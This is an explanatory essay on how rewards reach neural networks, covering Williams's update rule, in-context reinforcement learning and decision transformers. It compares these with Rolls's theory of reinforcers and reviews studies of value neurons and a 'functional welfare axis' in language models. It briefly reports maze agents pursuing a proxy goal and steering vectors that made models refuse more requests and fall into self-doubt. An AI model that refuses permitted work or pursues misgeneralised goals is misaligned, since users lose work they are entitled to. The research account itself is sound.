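# Rewards given to AI models as inputs: in-context reinforcement learning, return-conditioned models and the idea of a reinforcer

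## Two routes by which a reward can reach a neural network

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program gets better at a task by trial and error, using numbers called rewards that score how its attempts turn out. In most reinforcement learning with neural networks, a training program uses the reward to adjust the network between attempts, and the network never receives the reward as input. Some networks do receive it as input, and they can get better at a new task without any change to their internal settings.

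### The basic terms

*Reinforcement learning*, Haas's guide for philosophers of mind, starts from an agent and an environment. The agent receives observations and chooses actions. The environment is everything outside the agent that the agent cannot change at will, and it supplies the next observation and a reward. A policy is the rule that maps observations to actions. An episode is one attempt with a beginning and an end, such as a game of chess, and a trajectory is the record of the observations and actions in an episode.

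The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, or over what remains of it. A chess program might get a reward of 1 for winning and 0 after every earlier move, so a good opening move can bring no immediate reward and still be part of an episode with a return of 1. The value of a situation is the return an agent can expect from it. In Haas's example, drinking coffee is rewarding, and grinding the beans has value because it leads to drinking the coffee.

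In modern systems the policy is usually a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called weights. A forward pass runs the function once, from input to output. Changing the weights usually requires a second computation, the backward pass, which calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the result. Moeini, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* that backward passes through large networks take a lot of memory and computation, which is a practical reason to want learning that doesn't need them.

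The transformer is the type of network used in today's language models. Its input is a sequence of tokens, which may be pieces of words or may encode observations, actions and rewards. In each layer, an operation called attention combines information from different positions in the sequence, and how much each position contributes depends on the tokens themselves. The network's context is everything it receives at the moment it acts. In in-context learning, the network picks up a task from its context without any change to its weights. For example, a language model given "sea: mer, dog: chien, house:" will usually continue with "maison".

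In in-context reinforcement learning, a model makes better choices as its context accumulates a record of earlier attempts and the rewards they received. Moeini and colleagues trace the idea back to 2016, though the name dates from 2023.

### The reward as a multiplier

The classic recipe for training a policy directly from reward comes from Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*. The network takes an input, computes a probability for each possible action and draws one action at random. The environment scores that action. Then the weights change. In present-day notation, the simplest version of the rule is:

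Δθ = α · r · ∇θ log πθ(a | s)

Here θ stands for the weights, Δθ for the change in them, s for the input, a for the action taken and r for the reward. The expression πθ(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a on input s. The gradient ∇θ gives the direction to move the weights that most steeply increases the quantity written after it. The step size α is a positive number that keeps the changes moderate.

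The gradient gives the direction that makes the action just taken more likely, and the reward sets how far the weights move. A reward of 2 moves them twice as far as a reward of 1, a reward of 0 leaves them unchanged, and a negative reward moves them the opposite way. For tasks with many steps and one reward at the end, Williams adds up the gradients for all the actions in the episode and multiplies the sum by that reward. Every action gets the same credit, whether or not it helped, so it takes many episodes for the useful ones to stand out.

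The policy in this formula is a function of the input, s, and the weights, θ, but not of the reward. The reward multiplies the update after the network has computed its probabilities and acted. When the next input arrives, the only trace of the reward is any change it made to θ.

In Williams's 1992 description, the environment sends the reward to every unit in the network, but each unit uses it only to change its weights, not to compute an output. In current practice, a separate piece of software, the optimizer, does the multiplication and writes the new weights. *Models Don't Get Reward*, an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, compares the process to telling a hundred dogs to sit and breeding from those that do, which eventually produces a dog that sits even though no dog was ever given a biscuit. The analogy is loose, because a gradient update modifies one network and does not choose among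 many, but it correctly shows that training can produce a behavior without giving the model the reward as an input.

### One payment by both routes

Suppose a network with a single adjustable number, z, plays a slot machine with two arms. The network converts z, a logit, into the probability of pulling arm 1, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). At the start z is 0, so p is 0.5. The network pulls arm 1 and receives a reward of 1.

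For a policy of this form, the gradient of the log-probability works out at 1 − p after a pull of arm 1 and at −p after a pull of arm 2. With a step size of 1, the update is:

Δz = 1 × 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5

The logit rises to 0.5 and the probability of arm 1 to about 0.62. If the machine had paid −1, the probability would have fallen to about 0.38. A second payment of 1 from arm 1 would add only 0.38 to the logit, because the gradient is now 1 − 0.62. The probability would then reach about 0.71.

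Williams proved that the average update follows the slope of the expected reward, and the same numbers illustrate this. Suppose arm 1 always gives a reward of 1 and arm 2 always gives 0. At the start the network pulls each arm half the time, so the update is 0.5 half the time and 0 otherwise, an average of 0.25. The expected reward is p, and the slope of p with respect to z at that point is p(1 − p), also 0.25. Williams's rule can also subtract a baseline from the reward, such as a running average of earlier rewards. If that average were 0.5, the reward of 1 would raise the logit by 0.25 instead of 0.5.

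Now take a second network, whose weights no longer change. Its input includes a record of the last pull. Suppose it learned in earlier training to compute its logit by multiplying the recorded reward by a code for the arm, which is +0.5 for arm 1 and −0.5 for arm 2. With an empty record, the logit is 0 and the probability of arm 1 is 0.5. With the record "arm 1, reward 1", the logit is 0.5 and the probability is 0.62. After the first pull, the two networks have the same probabilities for any reward and either arm, so someone who watched only the choices up to that point could not tell them apart.

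The two networks differ in how the effect of a reward can be undone or changed. Erasing the record returns the second network to 0.5, while the first stays at 0.62 because it has no record to erase. Changing the recorded 1 to −1 makes the second network give 0.38 on its next forward pass. Getting the same result from the first would require reversing the old update and carrying out a new one.

The match also becomes harder to maintain after the second pull, because the first network's second update depends on the result of its first. To keep matching it, a frozen network must work through the record in order and apply something like Williams's rule at each entry, which the simple multiplication above cannot do.

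Some mathematical evidence suggests that transformers can do this kind of thing. It concerns policy evaluation, the task of estimating the value of each situation under a fixed policy. A standard method, temporal difference learning, repeatedly moves an estimate towards the reward just received plus the estimate for the next situation. Proofs showed that a simplified transformer with carefully chosen weights performs one such step in each layer, so a single forward pass makes a series of updates. *Beyond Linear Attention* (2026) extends this analysis to softmax attention, the standard form. These results are about estimating values, which is only part of choosing well, and a proof that suitable weights exist is little evidence that a given trained network has them.

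The explanation is less settled for trained networks. *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats a learning process inside the forward pass as the only plausible explanation of improvement with fixed weights. Moeini and colleagues call this a hypothesis, and for the early systems they give another explanation: the network identifies which of its training tasks the new one resembles and acts as it would have in that task. The two explanations can predict different behavior on the slot machine. If a network had trained only on machines where one arm always pays 1 and the other always pays 0, a single payment would identify the better arm, and the network's probability of choosing that arm could rise from 0.5 to almost 1. If the network carried out Williams's rule with a step size of 1, the probability would rise to 0.62.

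Either way, the frozen network got its ability from an earlier stage of training. In what Moeini and colleagues call supervised pretraining, the network learns to reproduce recorded actions, often those of other learning programs. In reinforcement pretraining, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the weights over many tasks while the network receives its own history as input. If that history includes rewards, the same reward can take both routes during training, entering the context for the next choice and scaling a change in the weights. Updates like Williams's can therefore produce a network that learns from reward in its forward pass. The formula specifies how the reward reaches the network during an update, but not what sort of network the updates will eventually produce.

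### Four cases

Reward can be involved in four distinct ways. The table shows each for the slot machine after one pull of arm 1 that paid 1, although a target return needs no earlier pull.

| Case | What the network receives before its next choice | What the number does to the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Training-only reward | The choice between the arms, with no mention of the payment | It scales an update |
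| Past rewards as input | An encoded record: arm 1, 1 | Nothing; they stay fixed |
| Target return as input | A requested return, such as 1 | Nothing; they stay fixed |
| Score written as text | A prompt containing "arm 1" and then "Reward: 1" | Nothing; they stay fixed |

The last three rows describe a network in use after training. When past rewards are given as input, the reward number itself goes into the network. Moeini and colleagues describe a common arrangement in which each token combines the previous action, the reward that followed it and the current observation. Algorithm distillation, which trains a transformer to predict the actions in other programs' learning histories, works this way.

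A target return, by contrast, represents an outcome that somebody asks for, and the network receives it before it acts. Decision transformers, which predict actions given a desired return, are the main example. Usually, software updates the target after each step according to the reward received, so actual rewards still enter the context indirectly.

Sources differ on whether this counts as in-context reinforcement learning. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026), a survey, defines the approach as adaptation through the context rather than through changes to the weights. The context may hold rewards, requested returns, demonstrations or comments in ordinary language. Moeini and colleagues also look for improvement as the context grows, and they exclude the original decision transformer from their survey because it did not show any. On both accounts, the context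 can consist of demonstrations without rewards, so calling a method in-context reinforcement learning does not establish that the network received a reward.

The fourth case needs no special training. Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Is Enough*, gave language models a task, scored each answer, and posed the task again with all the earlier answers and scores in the prompt. They put the word "Reward" before each score as a hint about what the number meant. The answers improved over the rounds, which Song and colleagues interpret as reinforcement learning happening in the forward pass.

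Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, ran a similar procedure but reversed, randomized or removed the scores. The improvement remained almost unchanged. At least in their experiments, a reward could be present in the context and have very little effect on the result. Each of the three input cases therefore needs an experiment to determine whether the number matters.

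Rewards for AI models are usually compared with rewards for animals. Haas cites an argument by Juechems and Summerfield that living things seem to have no channel for reward separate from the senses. An apple's taste, for example, is an observation like any other, and the animal has to assign it a value. A reward in the context resembles the apple more than a reward used as a multiplier in a training program does, because the network receives it along with its other inputs. But the network would receive a temperature reading the same way, and the neuroscientist Edmund Rolls requires more of a reinforcer, which he defines as a stimulus that is a goal for action.

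A network may take in a reward and represent it while it runs, or the reward may only change the network's weights. Is the first kind of reward closer to a reinforcer in Rolls's sense? If so, does the network act to obtain the reward, or does it only use the reward as information about which action to choose?

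## What makes a stimulus a reinforcer and a goal

In *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, Rolls (2025) defines emotions as the states that reinforcers, meaning rewards and punishers, bring about when they arrive, end or fail to arrive. A reward here is anything an animal will work for, such as food, a pleasant touch or praise, whereas in machine learning it is a number. A punisher is anything an animal will escape from or avoid. Both serve as goals for almost any action the animal can learn.

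Winning a large sum of money can produce happiness, and the sound of a fast-approaching bus can produce fear. When an expected reward doesn't come, the result may be anger if something can be done about it and sadness if not. The end of a pain brings relief. These patterns apply separately to each reinforcer, so missing out on ice cream produces a different emotion from missing out on a hug.

The definition does not mention feelings. Rolls treats conscious feeling as a further problem, offers only a hypothesis about it, and thinks the states behind goal-directed action need not be conscious. Showing that a system has such states would therefore not show that it feels anything.

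### Where reinforcers come from

A primary reinforcer works without learning. For example, an animal escapes from a painful stimulus the first time it meets one. Rolls estimates that genes specify about 100 primary reinforcers. *Emotion, motivation, decision-making, the orbitofrontal cortex, anterior cingulate cortex, and the amygdala* (Rolls, 2023) lists many of them, including salt (a reward for an animal short of it), bitter tastes, novelty, reputation and solving an intellectual problem. A secondary reinforcer gets its power by association with another reinforcer. For example, the sight of a food becomes reinforcing when it regularly comes before the flavor.

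Rolls gives an evolutionary explanation for why genes specify goals. An animal with built-in goals can learn whatever actions achieve them. Genes sometimes specify responses directly, as when chicks peck at small grains without having to learn it, but building in many such responses would take a lot of genetic information and leave the animal inflexible. Genes explain where an animal's primary reinforcers come from, but they are not part of the definition of a reinforcer, so an artificial system isn't excluded from having reinforcers just because it has no genes.

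### From stimulus to action

Rolls divides the learning into two stages. In stimulus–reward learning, an animal associates one stimulus with another. If a monkey puts an unfamiliar object in its mouth and it tastes sweet, the monkey will reach for the object on the next trial. The sight of the object now carries an expected value and produces a state that motivates the monkey to get it. If the experimenter then makes the object taste of salt, the monkey stops reaching and may push it away. This learning can take only one trial.

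In action–outcome learning, the animal learns which action obtains the reward, such as picking a fruit or, for a person, paying in a shop. This stage is usually slower because it takes trial and error, though an animal can save time by reusing an action it learned for another reward.

Rolls assigns the two stages to different parts of the brain. The orbitofrontal cortex, above the eyes, represents value, while the anterior cingulate cortex links actions to outcomes. In *Emotion and decision-making explained*, Rolls (2015) says one reason for having an emotional state is that it lasts through any delay between recognizing a goal and acting on it.

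Motivation and emotion differ in their timing. Motivation is the state while the reward is still to come, and emotion is the state once it has arrived or failed to arrive. Rolls gives the example of an offer of fruit juice with a probability of 0.5. If the juice is worth 1 and nothing is worth 0, then:

expected value = 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

Before the outcome, the motivational state has a value of 0.5. Afterwards, the emotional state has a value of 1 if the juice came and 0 if it didn't. The prediction error is the value of what arrived minus the value the animal expected, so it is +0.5 with juice and −0.5 without. Some neurons in the macaque orbitofrontal cortex respond specifically when an expected reward does not come. Disappointment can itself be motivating, so an animal may work harder after missing a reward than before.

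### Why reflexes, conditioned responses and habits are left out

Some behavior that looks like pursuit of a reward is a fixed response. *Euglena*, a single-celled organism, swims towards light but can't learn to do anything else to get it. Rolls reserves the word "reward" for cases where an animal can learn an arbitrary action to get the stimulus. One check is to train opposite actions. If a rat can learn equally well to raise or lower its tail for food, no built-in link between food and tail movement explains the behavior. Paul and Mendl (2018), in *Animal emotion*, describe guinea pigs that learned to turn their heads left or right at the sound of a buzzer, and then learned the reverse.

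In classical conditioning, Pavlov's procedure, a bell repeatedly comes before food until the bell alone makes a dog salivate. The food comes whatever the dog does. The bell can trigger salivation directly, so the dog doesn't need any state that represents the food as something to obtain. Rolls supports excluding classical conditioning from his account of emotion with evidence from people with damage to the amygdala, deep in the temporal lobe. The damage can impair conditioned responses while leaving most emotional behavior and feelings almost unchanged. This is good evidence that conditioned responses are a poor measure of emotion, but weaker evidence that emotion depends on goals for action.

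Habits are harder to exclude, because they begin as learned actions that a reward has strengthened. With enough practice, the stimulus triggers the response by itself, and the reward's current value no longer affects it. An animal can avoid a punisher by habit while showing very few of the signs of emotion, such as a raised heart rate. In *What are Emotional States and Their Functions?*, Rolls (2018) excludes habits partly for emphasis, because the evolutionary advantage of emotion is clearest when a goal controls the behavior. The exclusion is therefore to some extent a choice of definition.

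In Rolls's account, habits have their own training signal. The dopamine system sends prediction errors to the striatum, a region below the cortex, and these gradually strengthen or weaken the link between stimulus and response. This is the part of the theory closest to a training-only reward, which also changes a system's tendencies without being a goal in the process. The comparison covers only how the learning works, and a network trained this way might still end up with goals.

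### The devaluation test

A habit and a goal-directed action can look identical while the reward keeps its value. To tell them apart, an experimenter lowers the reward's value outside the task and then observes whether the animal still performs the action.

Suppose a hungry rat has learned that pressing a lever produces food pellets and pulling a chain produces juice, each with a probability of 0.5. If both outcomes have a value of 1, each action has an expected value of 0.5. The experimenter then removes the rat from the apparatus and lets it eat pellets until it stops. The pellets are now worth 0 to the rat, but the juice is still worth about 1, because satiety is largely specific to the food eaten. People who have just eaten their fill of one food also rate its pleasantness at zero but still want other foods.

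Back in the apparatus, the experimenter delivers neither pellets nor juice, so that the rat can't learn anything new from the results. If the rat's actions depend on its goals, it works out their worth afresh:

lever: 0.5 × 0 = 0

chain: 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

If the rat presses the lever to get the food, it leaves the lever alone from the start and goes on pulling the chain. If pressing has become a habit, the rat presses as before, because the meal did not change its stored tendency to press. The chain is a control, since a rat that was merely sleepy after its meal would neglect both.

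Paul and Mendl describe an experiment by Colwill and Rescorla with the same design, except that illness replaced satiety. Rats learned to press a lever for one food and pull a chain for another. The experimenters then paired one of the foods with injections of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. Afterwards the rats reduced the action that had produced that food considerably more than the other action. They must have learned which food each action produced, not just that both actions produced food.

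Balleine and Dickinson concluded that an animal sometimes has to experience an outcome in its new state before a change in the outcome's value can affect its actions. This complicates Rolls's account, in which an animal won't act for a devalued reward the next time it has the chance. In a 1992 experiment that Paul and Mendl also describe, Balleine trained well-fed rats to press a lever for an unfamiliar food, then made some of them hungry. The hungry rats pressed no more than the others. Only rats that had already tasted the food while hungry adjusted their pressing to its new value.

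This doesn't have to contradict Rolls, because a rat that eats pellets until it stops has tasted them as they lost their appeal, whereas Balleine's well-fed rats had never tasted the new food when hungry. But an agent may fail a devaluation test either because its behavior is a habit or because it hasn't yet learned that the outcome changed in value. An experimenter who devalues a score in a language model's prompt has to distinguish between the same two explanations.

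### Five tests for a reinforcer

The five tests below are an interpretation of Rolls's theory, since Rolls does not provide a checklist. They are written to apply to neural networks as well as animals.

1. The system that acts receives the signal. Rolls hardly needs to say this about animals, which taste the food and feel the pain. For a neural network it can easily be false.
2. The signal changes later actions because it followed an earlier one. If the same signals arrive at random, or with their values reversed, the behavior should come out differently.
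3. The system represents the signal as good or bad, and not only as large or small.
4. The outcome's current worth controls the action, so that the action drops away when the outcome loses its value.
5. Getting the outcome, or missing it, produces a state that affects other things the system does.

Rolls formally defines an instrumental reinforcer as a stimulus that changes the future probability of an action when its arrival, end or absence depends on that action. The requirement that later actions change because of the signal comes from this definition. Later behavior can also change for other reasons. Kwon and colleagues' language models, for example, improved even with reversed scores.

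The difference between good and large is visible in brain recordings. Neurons in a macaque's primary taste cortex respond to a taste in much the same way whether or not the animal is full, but in the orbitofrontal cortex, the response to a food falls to zero as the animal becomes full. Rolls also reports an experiment in which people smelled the same cheesy odor labeled either "Cheddar cheese" or "Body odor". They rated it as more pleasant with the first label, and activity in the medial orbitofrontal cortex followed the ratings. A network's encoding of the difference between a 3 and a 9 resembles the taste cortex's response. Evidence of valence would require a representation that changes when the worth of the number changes.

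The last test connects reinforcers to emotion and is the vaguest. Rolls's 2018 chapter lists effects that an emotional state can have beyond the action itself. The state may change the heart rate, bring back memories that match the mood, or keep an animal pursuing a goal for minutes after the event that triggered it. The effect on heart rate doesn't apply to a network, but an unexpectedly low score could in principle affect how the network approaches an unrelated task. Rolls gives no minimum number or strength for these effects.

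A system can pass some of these tests and fail others. For example, an animal acting from habit has received food and changed its behavior because of it, but fails the test of current worth.

### The thinner sense of "reinforcer"

Many people use "reinforcer" for anything that, when it follows a response, changes how often that response occurs. Rolls's formal definition, read by itself, means the same thing. The requirement that the stimulus be a goal comes from the rest of his theory.

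The two senses apply differently to the slot machine. In the thin sense, the payment reinforced the first network's choice of arm 1, though a payment that never reaches the network is not strictly a stimulus. But the update is no evidence that the network chose arm 1 in order to be paid. The second network passes the first test, but it could have used the number only as a clue to which arm was better.

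### Objections to the theory

Definitions of this kind are often criticized as circular. If a reward is whatever an animal works for, saying that a rat works for food because food is rewarding explains nothing. But the theory also predicts that a rat that will press a lever for a food should learn an unrelated action for it, and should do less of both when it is full. Rolls also gives a separate reason why sweet tastes are rewarding, which is that they signal energy. Such reasons are less convincing for rewards such as solving an intellectual problem, where Rolls suggests only that the practice might be adaptive.

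The definition may also be too broad. Breathing is on the list of primary rewards, but ordinary breathing causes no noticeable emotion. In a 2018 chapter, Rolls asks whether some rewards cause no emotion, or some emotions have no reward or punisher behind them, and argues that the definition is still useful if such exceptions are few and easy to mark off. But there is a risk of explaining the exceptions away. When Brosch and Sander proposed that values such as achievement and tradition shape emotions, Rolls replied that these are values and therefore instrumental reinforcers. Perhaps they are, but the way to find out is to test whether people will learn an arbitrary action to obtain them. Without that test, anything that causes an emotion can be labeled a reinforcer afterwards.

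Killcross (2000), in *Reinforcement and punishment*, objected that almost all the evidence for an earlier version of the theory came from experiments on non-human primates. Killcross thought that Rolls might have missed what other work had to offer on the relation between reward and punishment and on what makes an action instrumental. Rolls now defends the emphasis on primates by arguing that rodents' brains process reward very differently from those of monkeys and humans. This reply is fair for brain regions but less so for behavior, since some of the most careful work on goal-directed action used rats. Rolls has moved some way towards that work, and in the 2025 paper lists the distinction between goal-directed action and habit among the points developed further.

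Berridge and Robinson treat wanting and liking as more separable than Rolls does, and they measure liking partly by facial reactions to sweet and bitter tastes. Rolls answers that these reactions survive in animals with only a brainstem left to control behavior, so they may have little to do with what an animal will work for. He adds that people's ratings of how pleasant a food is closely predict whether they eat it. But his claim is about what normally happens, and it doesn't settle whether an artificial system could pursue an outcome without any counterpart of liking it.

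Paul and Mendl call Rolls's definition prescriptive, meaning that it specifies what a scientist intends to study, not what people ordinarily mean by "emotion". Other prescriptive definitions cover different ranges of species. Anderson and Adolphs look for internal states that are positive or negative, vary in intensity, persist, and carry over into new situations, which might include states in fruit flies. Dickinson and Balleine tie emotion specifically to goal-directed learning, which restricts it to far fewer species. Paul and Mendl group Rolls's definition with those based on instrumental learning in general, but he requires the goal to control the behavior, so his definition is closer to Dickinson and Balleine's.

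They also point out that it can be hard to tell whether an animal is working for a reward at all. Pigeons will peck at a light that signals food, which looks like pecking to get the food. But when experimenters arranged for each peck at the light to prevent the food from coming, the pigeons still did not learn to stop.

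## Rewards that only change the weights, and the values they leave in the model

In the slot-machine example, a payment of 1 raised the first network's probability of pulling arm 1 from 0.5 to 0.62, although the payment was never an input to the network. This kind of reward does badly on the five tests for a reinforcer.

It fails the first outright, because the number goes to the optimizer. One could count the network and the optimizer together as the learner, and that larger system does receive the reward. But the optimizer chooses no actions, and developers usually leave it out when they deploy the finished network.

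The result on the second test is mixed. During training, the payment is a reinforcer in the thin sense. Once the weights are fixed, the next pull has the same probabilities whether the machine pays 1, −1 or nothing.

For the third and fifth tests there is nothing to examine. A network can't represent a number as good or bad if it never receives the number, and the arrival of a payment can't put it into any state. For the fourth test, suppose a currency collapse makes the payments worthless. The frozen network still chooses arm 1 for 62% of its pulls, like a rat that presses a lever out of habit.

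All this is about the reward number itself. Training might still leave the network with goals or values of some other kind.

### What the update strengthens

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that reward is a poor description of a trained policy's goal. Introductions to reinforcement learning often treat reward as the agent's goal, and Haas quotes a well-known version of this view, Sutton and Barto's reward hypothesis, on which goals and purposes amount to maximizing the expected return. But the update strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action. If those computations responded to a piece of cheese, the network becomes more likely to go for cheese. Nothing in the update makes the network represent or pursue the reward. A network might still come to pursue reward, for example if it learned from text how its own training works, but that would need a separate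 explanation.

*Maze-solving agents* analyzes a small network that moves through pictures of mazes. During training, the network earned a reward for reaching a piece of cheese, which was always somewhere in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the trained network sometimes went to it and sometimes went to the top-right corner. Both tendencies had earned rewards in training, so the reward alone could not determine which the network would learn.

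Turner's argument about what the update does is convincing, but a network trained this way could still have some internal measure of how well things are going. Two studies from 2026 found evidence of such a measure in language models.

### Value neurons and dopamine neurons

A model doesn't need a reward in its input to estimate its chance of success. A half-finished mathematics solution already contains evidence, such as a useful simplification or an algebra mistake. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for such estimates, mainly in versions of the language model Qwen 2.5 trained with reinforcement learning.

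They define the value of a partial answer as the probability that the model will reach a correct final answer if it continues from there. They trained a probe to test whether the model's activations contain this value. The probe is a small separate network that takes the activations at one layer and outputs a predicted value. They use "neuron" to mean a single number in the list of activations at that layer.

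The probe learned by temporal difference learning, so if it predicts 0.9 at one word and 0.6 at the next, training narrows the gap. Training also moves the last prediction towards 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong.

Xu and colleagues then removed inputs from the probe, starting with those that had the smallest weights. With under 1% of the neurons left, the probe predicted success about as well as before. They call the remaining neurons value neurons.

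Before the model starts its answer, the value neurons predict only moderately well whether it will be right. The score is the chance that they rank a question the model will get right above one it will get wrong, so guessing scores 0.5. Across four models and two sets of questions, the value neurons averaged 0.67. Predicting from question length alone averaged 0.62, and for one model it beat the value neurons on both sets. At the end of the answer, the value neurons mostly score above 0.8.

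To look for prediction errors, Xu and colleagues divided each answer into paragraphs. At the end of each paragraph they had the model finish the problem several times and counted how often it succeeded. If the success rate was 0.4 before a paragraph and 0.9 after it, then, leaving aside any discount for delay:

prediction error = 0.9 − 0.4 = +0.5

They trained a second probe to predict these errors, using only paragraphs where the error was larger than 0.3 in either direction. Again, a small fraction of the neurons was enough. One neuron in layer 5 peaked when the model found a key step and dipped when its reasoning went wrong. Xu and colleagues call such neurons dopamine neurons, after the brain cells that signal prediction errors. The comparison is loose, because dopamine helps change the connections between brain cells, whereas these neurons don't change the model's weights.

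At each paragraph, a model wrote four possible continuations, and the software kept the one the second probe scored highest. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, accuracy averaged 72.3% across three models, compared with 66.1% when the software chose among the four at random.

A probe can pick up information that the model never uses. Xu and colleagues therefore set the top 1% of value neurons in a single layer to zero and tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on MATH500. Accuracy fell from 75.2% to 37.0% when they did this in layer 2, 13.6% in layer 3, 29.4% in layer 4 and 1.2% in layer 5. It stayed at about 75% when they instead zeroed the same number of random neurons, or the neurons most important to a similar probe for predicting the next word.

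Zeroing the value neurons mostly damaged reasoning. In layer 2, it cut accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 93.0% to 52.8%. Accuracy on PopQA, which tests recall of facts, rose from 42.6% to 46.2%.

Xu and colleagues call these interventions preliminary. A probe trained on different answers might select different neurons. The value neurons might also overlap with the coordinates that carry unusually large activations, and zeroing those could disrupt the computation regardless of what they encode. This second concern is serious because Wanda, a selection method that considers activation size but not value, also cut accuracy in layer 3, to 48.2%. A more informative experiment would slightly raise or lower the value neurons' activations and check whether the model becomes slower or quicker to abandon an approach.

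The evidence also doesn't show that training by reward produced the value neurons. Xu and colleagues found them in general-purpose assistants such as Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and their main experiments don't compare the same model before and after reinforcement learning. Learning to predict text might be enough to produce these neurons.

### The functional welfare axis

Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026), in *How's it going?*, tried to isolate what a training-only reward does. They built a maze whose squares contained emoji of a ruler, a card index or a receipt, chosen because none has strong good or bad associations. Moving onto one emoji gave a positive reward, moving onto another gave a negative one, and the third gave a tiny penalty per step. The researchers call the tiles Gold, Mold and Path, but never showed the model those names. *functional-wellbeing*, a separate replication by Africa,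 gives the rewards as +20, −10 and −0.1.

The main model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, played through text prompts that gave its position and the symbols on the four neighboring squares. It answered each prompt with N, E, S or W. The reward went only to the training algorithm.

After training, the researchers averaged the model's activations at moves onto Gold and subtracted the average for moves onto the other two tiles. The result is a vector, a direction in the space of possible activations. They calculated a Mold vector the same way, and a pair of control vectors from the model before the maze training.

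In the trained model, the Gold and Mold vectors pointed in nearly opposite directions. The size of this effect is harder to interpret because each vector is calculated by subtracting an average that includes the other tile. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is −1 if they are exactly opposite and 0 if they are at right angles. If the activations for the three tiles all differed equally from one another, the subtraction alone would produce a cosine of −0.5. Africa got −0.54 with the same size of model, which is only slightly more negative.

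Better evidence comes from Han's reply to a question about a summary of the paper, also titled *How's it going?*. Han reported that the vectors still point in opposite directions when the researchers subtract only the Path average, whereas three equally different tiles would give a cosine of +0.5. Africa also found a cosine of −0.86 in a larger Qwen model, and +0.09 in a Llama model that hadn't mastered the maze.

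Han and colleagues then steered the models by adding a vector to their activations as they ran. On tasks unrelated to the maze, the Mold vector made models describe their state more negatively, refuse more requests, report less confidence in their answers and interrupt their reasoning with loops of self-doubt. The Gold vector had the opposite effects. Han and colleagues interpret the two vectors as the ends of a "functional welfare axis", an estimate of how well or badly the system is doing relative to its goals. They do not claim that the model experiences anything.

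Swapping which emoji earned the reward did not remove the effects, so a hidden preference for rulers can't explain them. The effects also held across model sizes, model families and reinforcement learning algorithms. The vectors even worked on models that had never trained on the maze, including models trained only to predict text, so reinforcement learning did not create the axis. It seems to have connected the maze to a distinction between success and failure that was already in the model.

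This is good evidence that a training-only reward can leave more than habits in a model. But reward may not be essential. The effects largely persisted when Han and colleagues replaced reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example outputs without any reward. Perhaps the model only has to learn which moves count as success, by whatever method.

### Does the axis work like a reward?

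The philosopher Iwan Williams (not the Williams of the 1992 update rule) accepts in *Do bots feel bad?* (2026) that the axis affects behavior, but doubts that it plays the role of pleasure and displeasure, which lead an animal to seek more or less of something. Self-doubt, refusals and low confidence don't clearly fit that pattern. An estimate of progress can also rise or fall without pleasure doing the same. People often get more anxious as they approach a goal, and a calm chess player can keep track of the odds without feeling much.

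Han and colleagues could fairly reply that they claimed to have found functional welfare, not pleasure. Iwan Williams's questions about what the axis represents are harder to answer. A value signal could register an outcome so that the agent chooses differently next time, or help the agent compare its options before it chooses, but the study doesn't establish that the axis does either.

Some of the measurements suggest that the model keeps a record of outcomes. The maze vectors were taken when the model picked its final move, with the neighboring tiles already listed in the prompt. On GSM8K, the researchers told the model whether its answer was right or wrong and measured the axis immediately afterwards. But they did not show that the model learns anything from this record. In the maze, learning from it was unnecessary because the training algorithm changed the weights directly.

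There is also little evidence that the axis helps to compare options. Han and colleagues don't report separate values for the four possible moves. The loops of self-doubt might reflect a simpler choice between continuing and trying something else, but they appeared on mathematics problems. The maze couldn't have shown such a choice, because every tile turns into Mold after a visit and the model can't retrace its steps.

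*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) counts the axis as evidence of functional welfare, because steering the model along it changes confidence, backtracking and refusals together. This result shows something about how the model works, but an estimate of likely success could have the same effects without being anything like a reward.

Iwan Williams proposes an experiment to test directly whether steering along the axis changes a model's later actions because it followed earlier ones. A model that has never trained on the maze would explore it with its weights fixed. After each move, the experimenter would steer the model along the axis in proportion to the reward that the move would have earned, and give it no feedback in words. If the axis works as a reward signal, the model should get better at finding Gold and stay better for a while after the steering stops. If the experimenter then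 reverses the steering, the model should start seeking Mold.

Another open question is whose success the axis tracks. Iwan Williams suggests measuring it while the model watches somebody else attempt a task.

### Received rewards, expected success and rewarded objects

Suppose a model correctly solves a mathematics problem, with good reason to be confident, but a faulty grader then puts a score of 0 into its context. A representation of the received reward should reflect the 0, while an estimate of success based on the work itself could stay high. The available evidence suggests that the value neurons represent the estimate, because they predict success before any score exists. The welfare axis might combine the two, since the researchers measured it both at the model's own moves and just after feedback.

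Expected success also differs from attraction to an object. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) studied a direction in Qwen3-8B that tracks the model's confidence that it is on the right course. They trained 50 versions of the model to pick a particular word, such as "grapefruit", from a list. They used direct preference optimization, which adjusts the weights using pairs of preferred and rejected answers, so the model receives no score. The chosen word had the highest value among the options in 21% of trials before training, close to chance, and in 36.2% afterwards.

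The increase appeared when the model produced the word, but not when the word was in the user's list. Artificially raising a word's value in the list didn't make the model choose it more often either. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the direction reflects the model's confidence in its own course, not how desirable the word is. The confidence also spread to other work. When asked to use their favored word in a program's variable names, the models wrote fewer explanatory comments, as the original model did when steered towards high confidence.

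A network can represent an object that once earned it a reward without representing either a reward or its chances of getting one. *Maze-solving agents* describes a "cheese vector" calculated from the difference between two forward passes. In one example, subtracting this vector about halfway through the network's computation made the agent avoid the cheese. A representation of the cheese was therefore helping to control where the agent went, even though the agent's input contained no reward.

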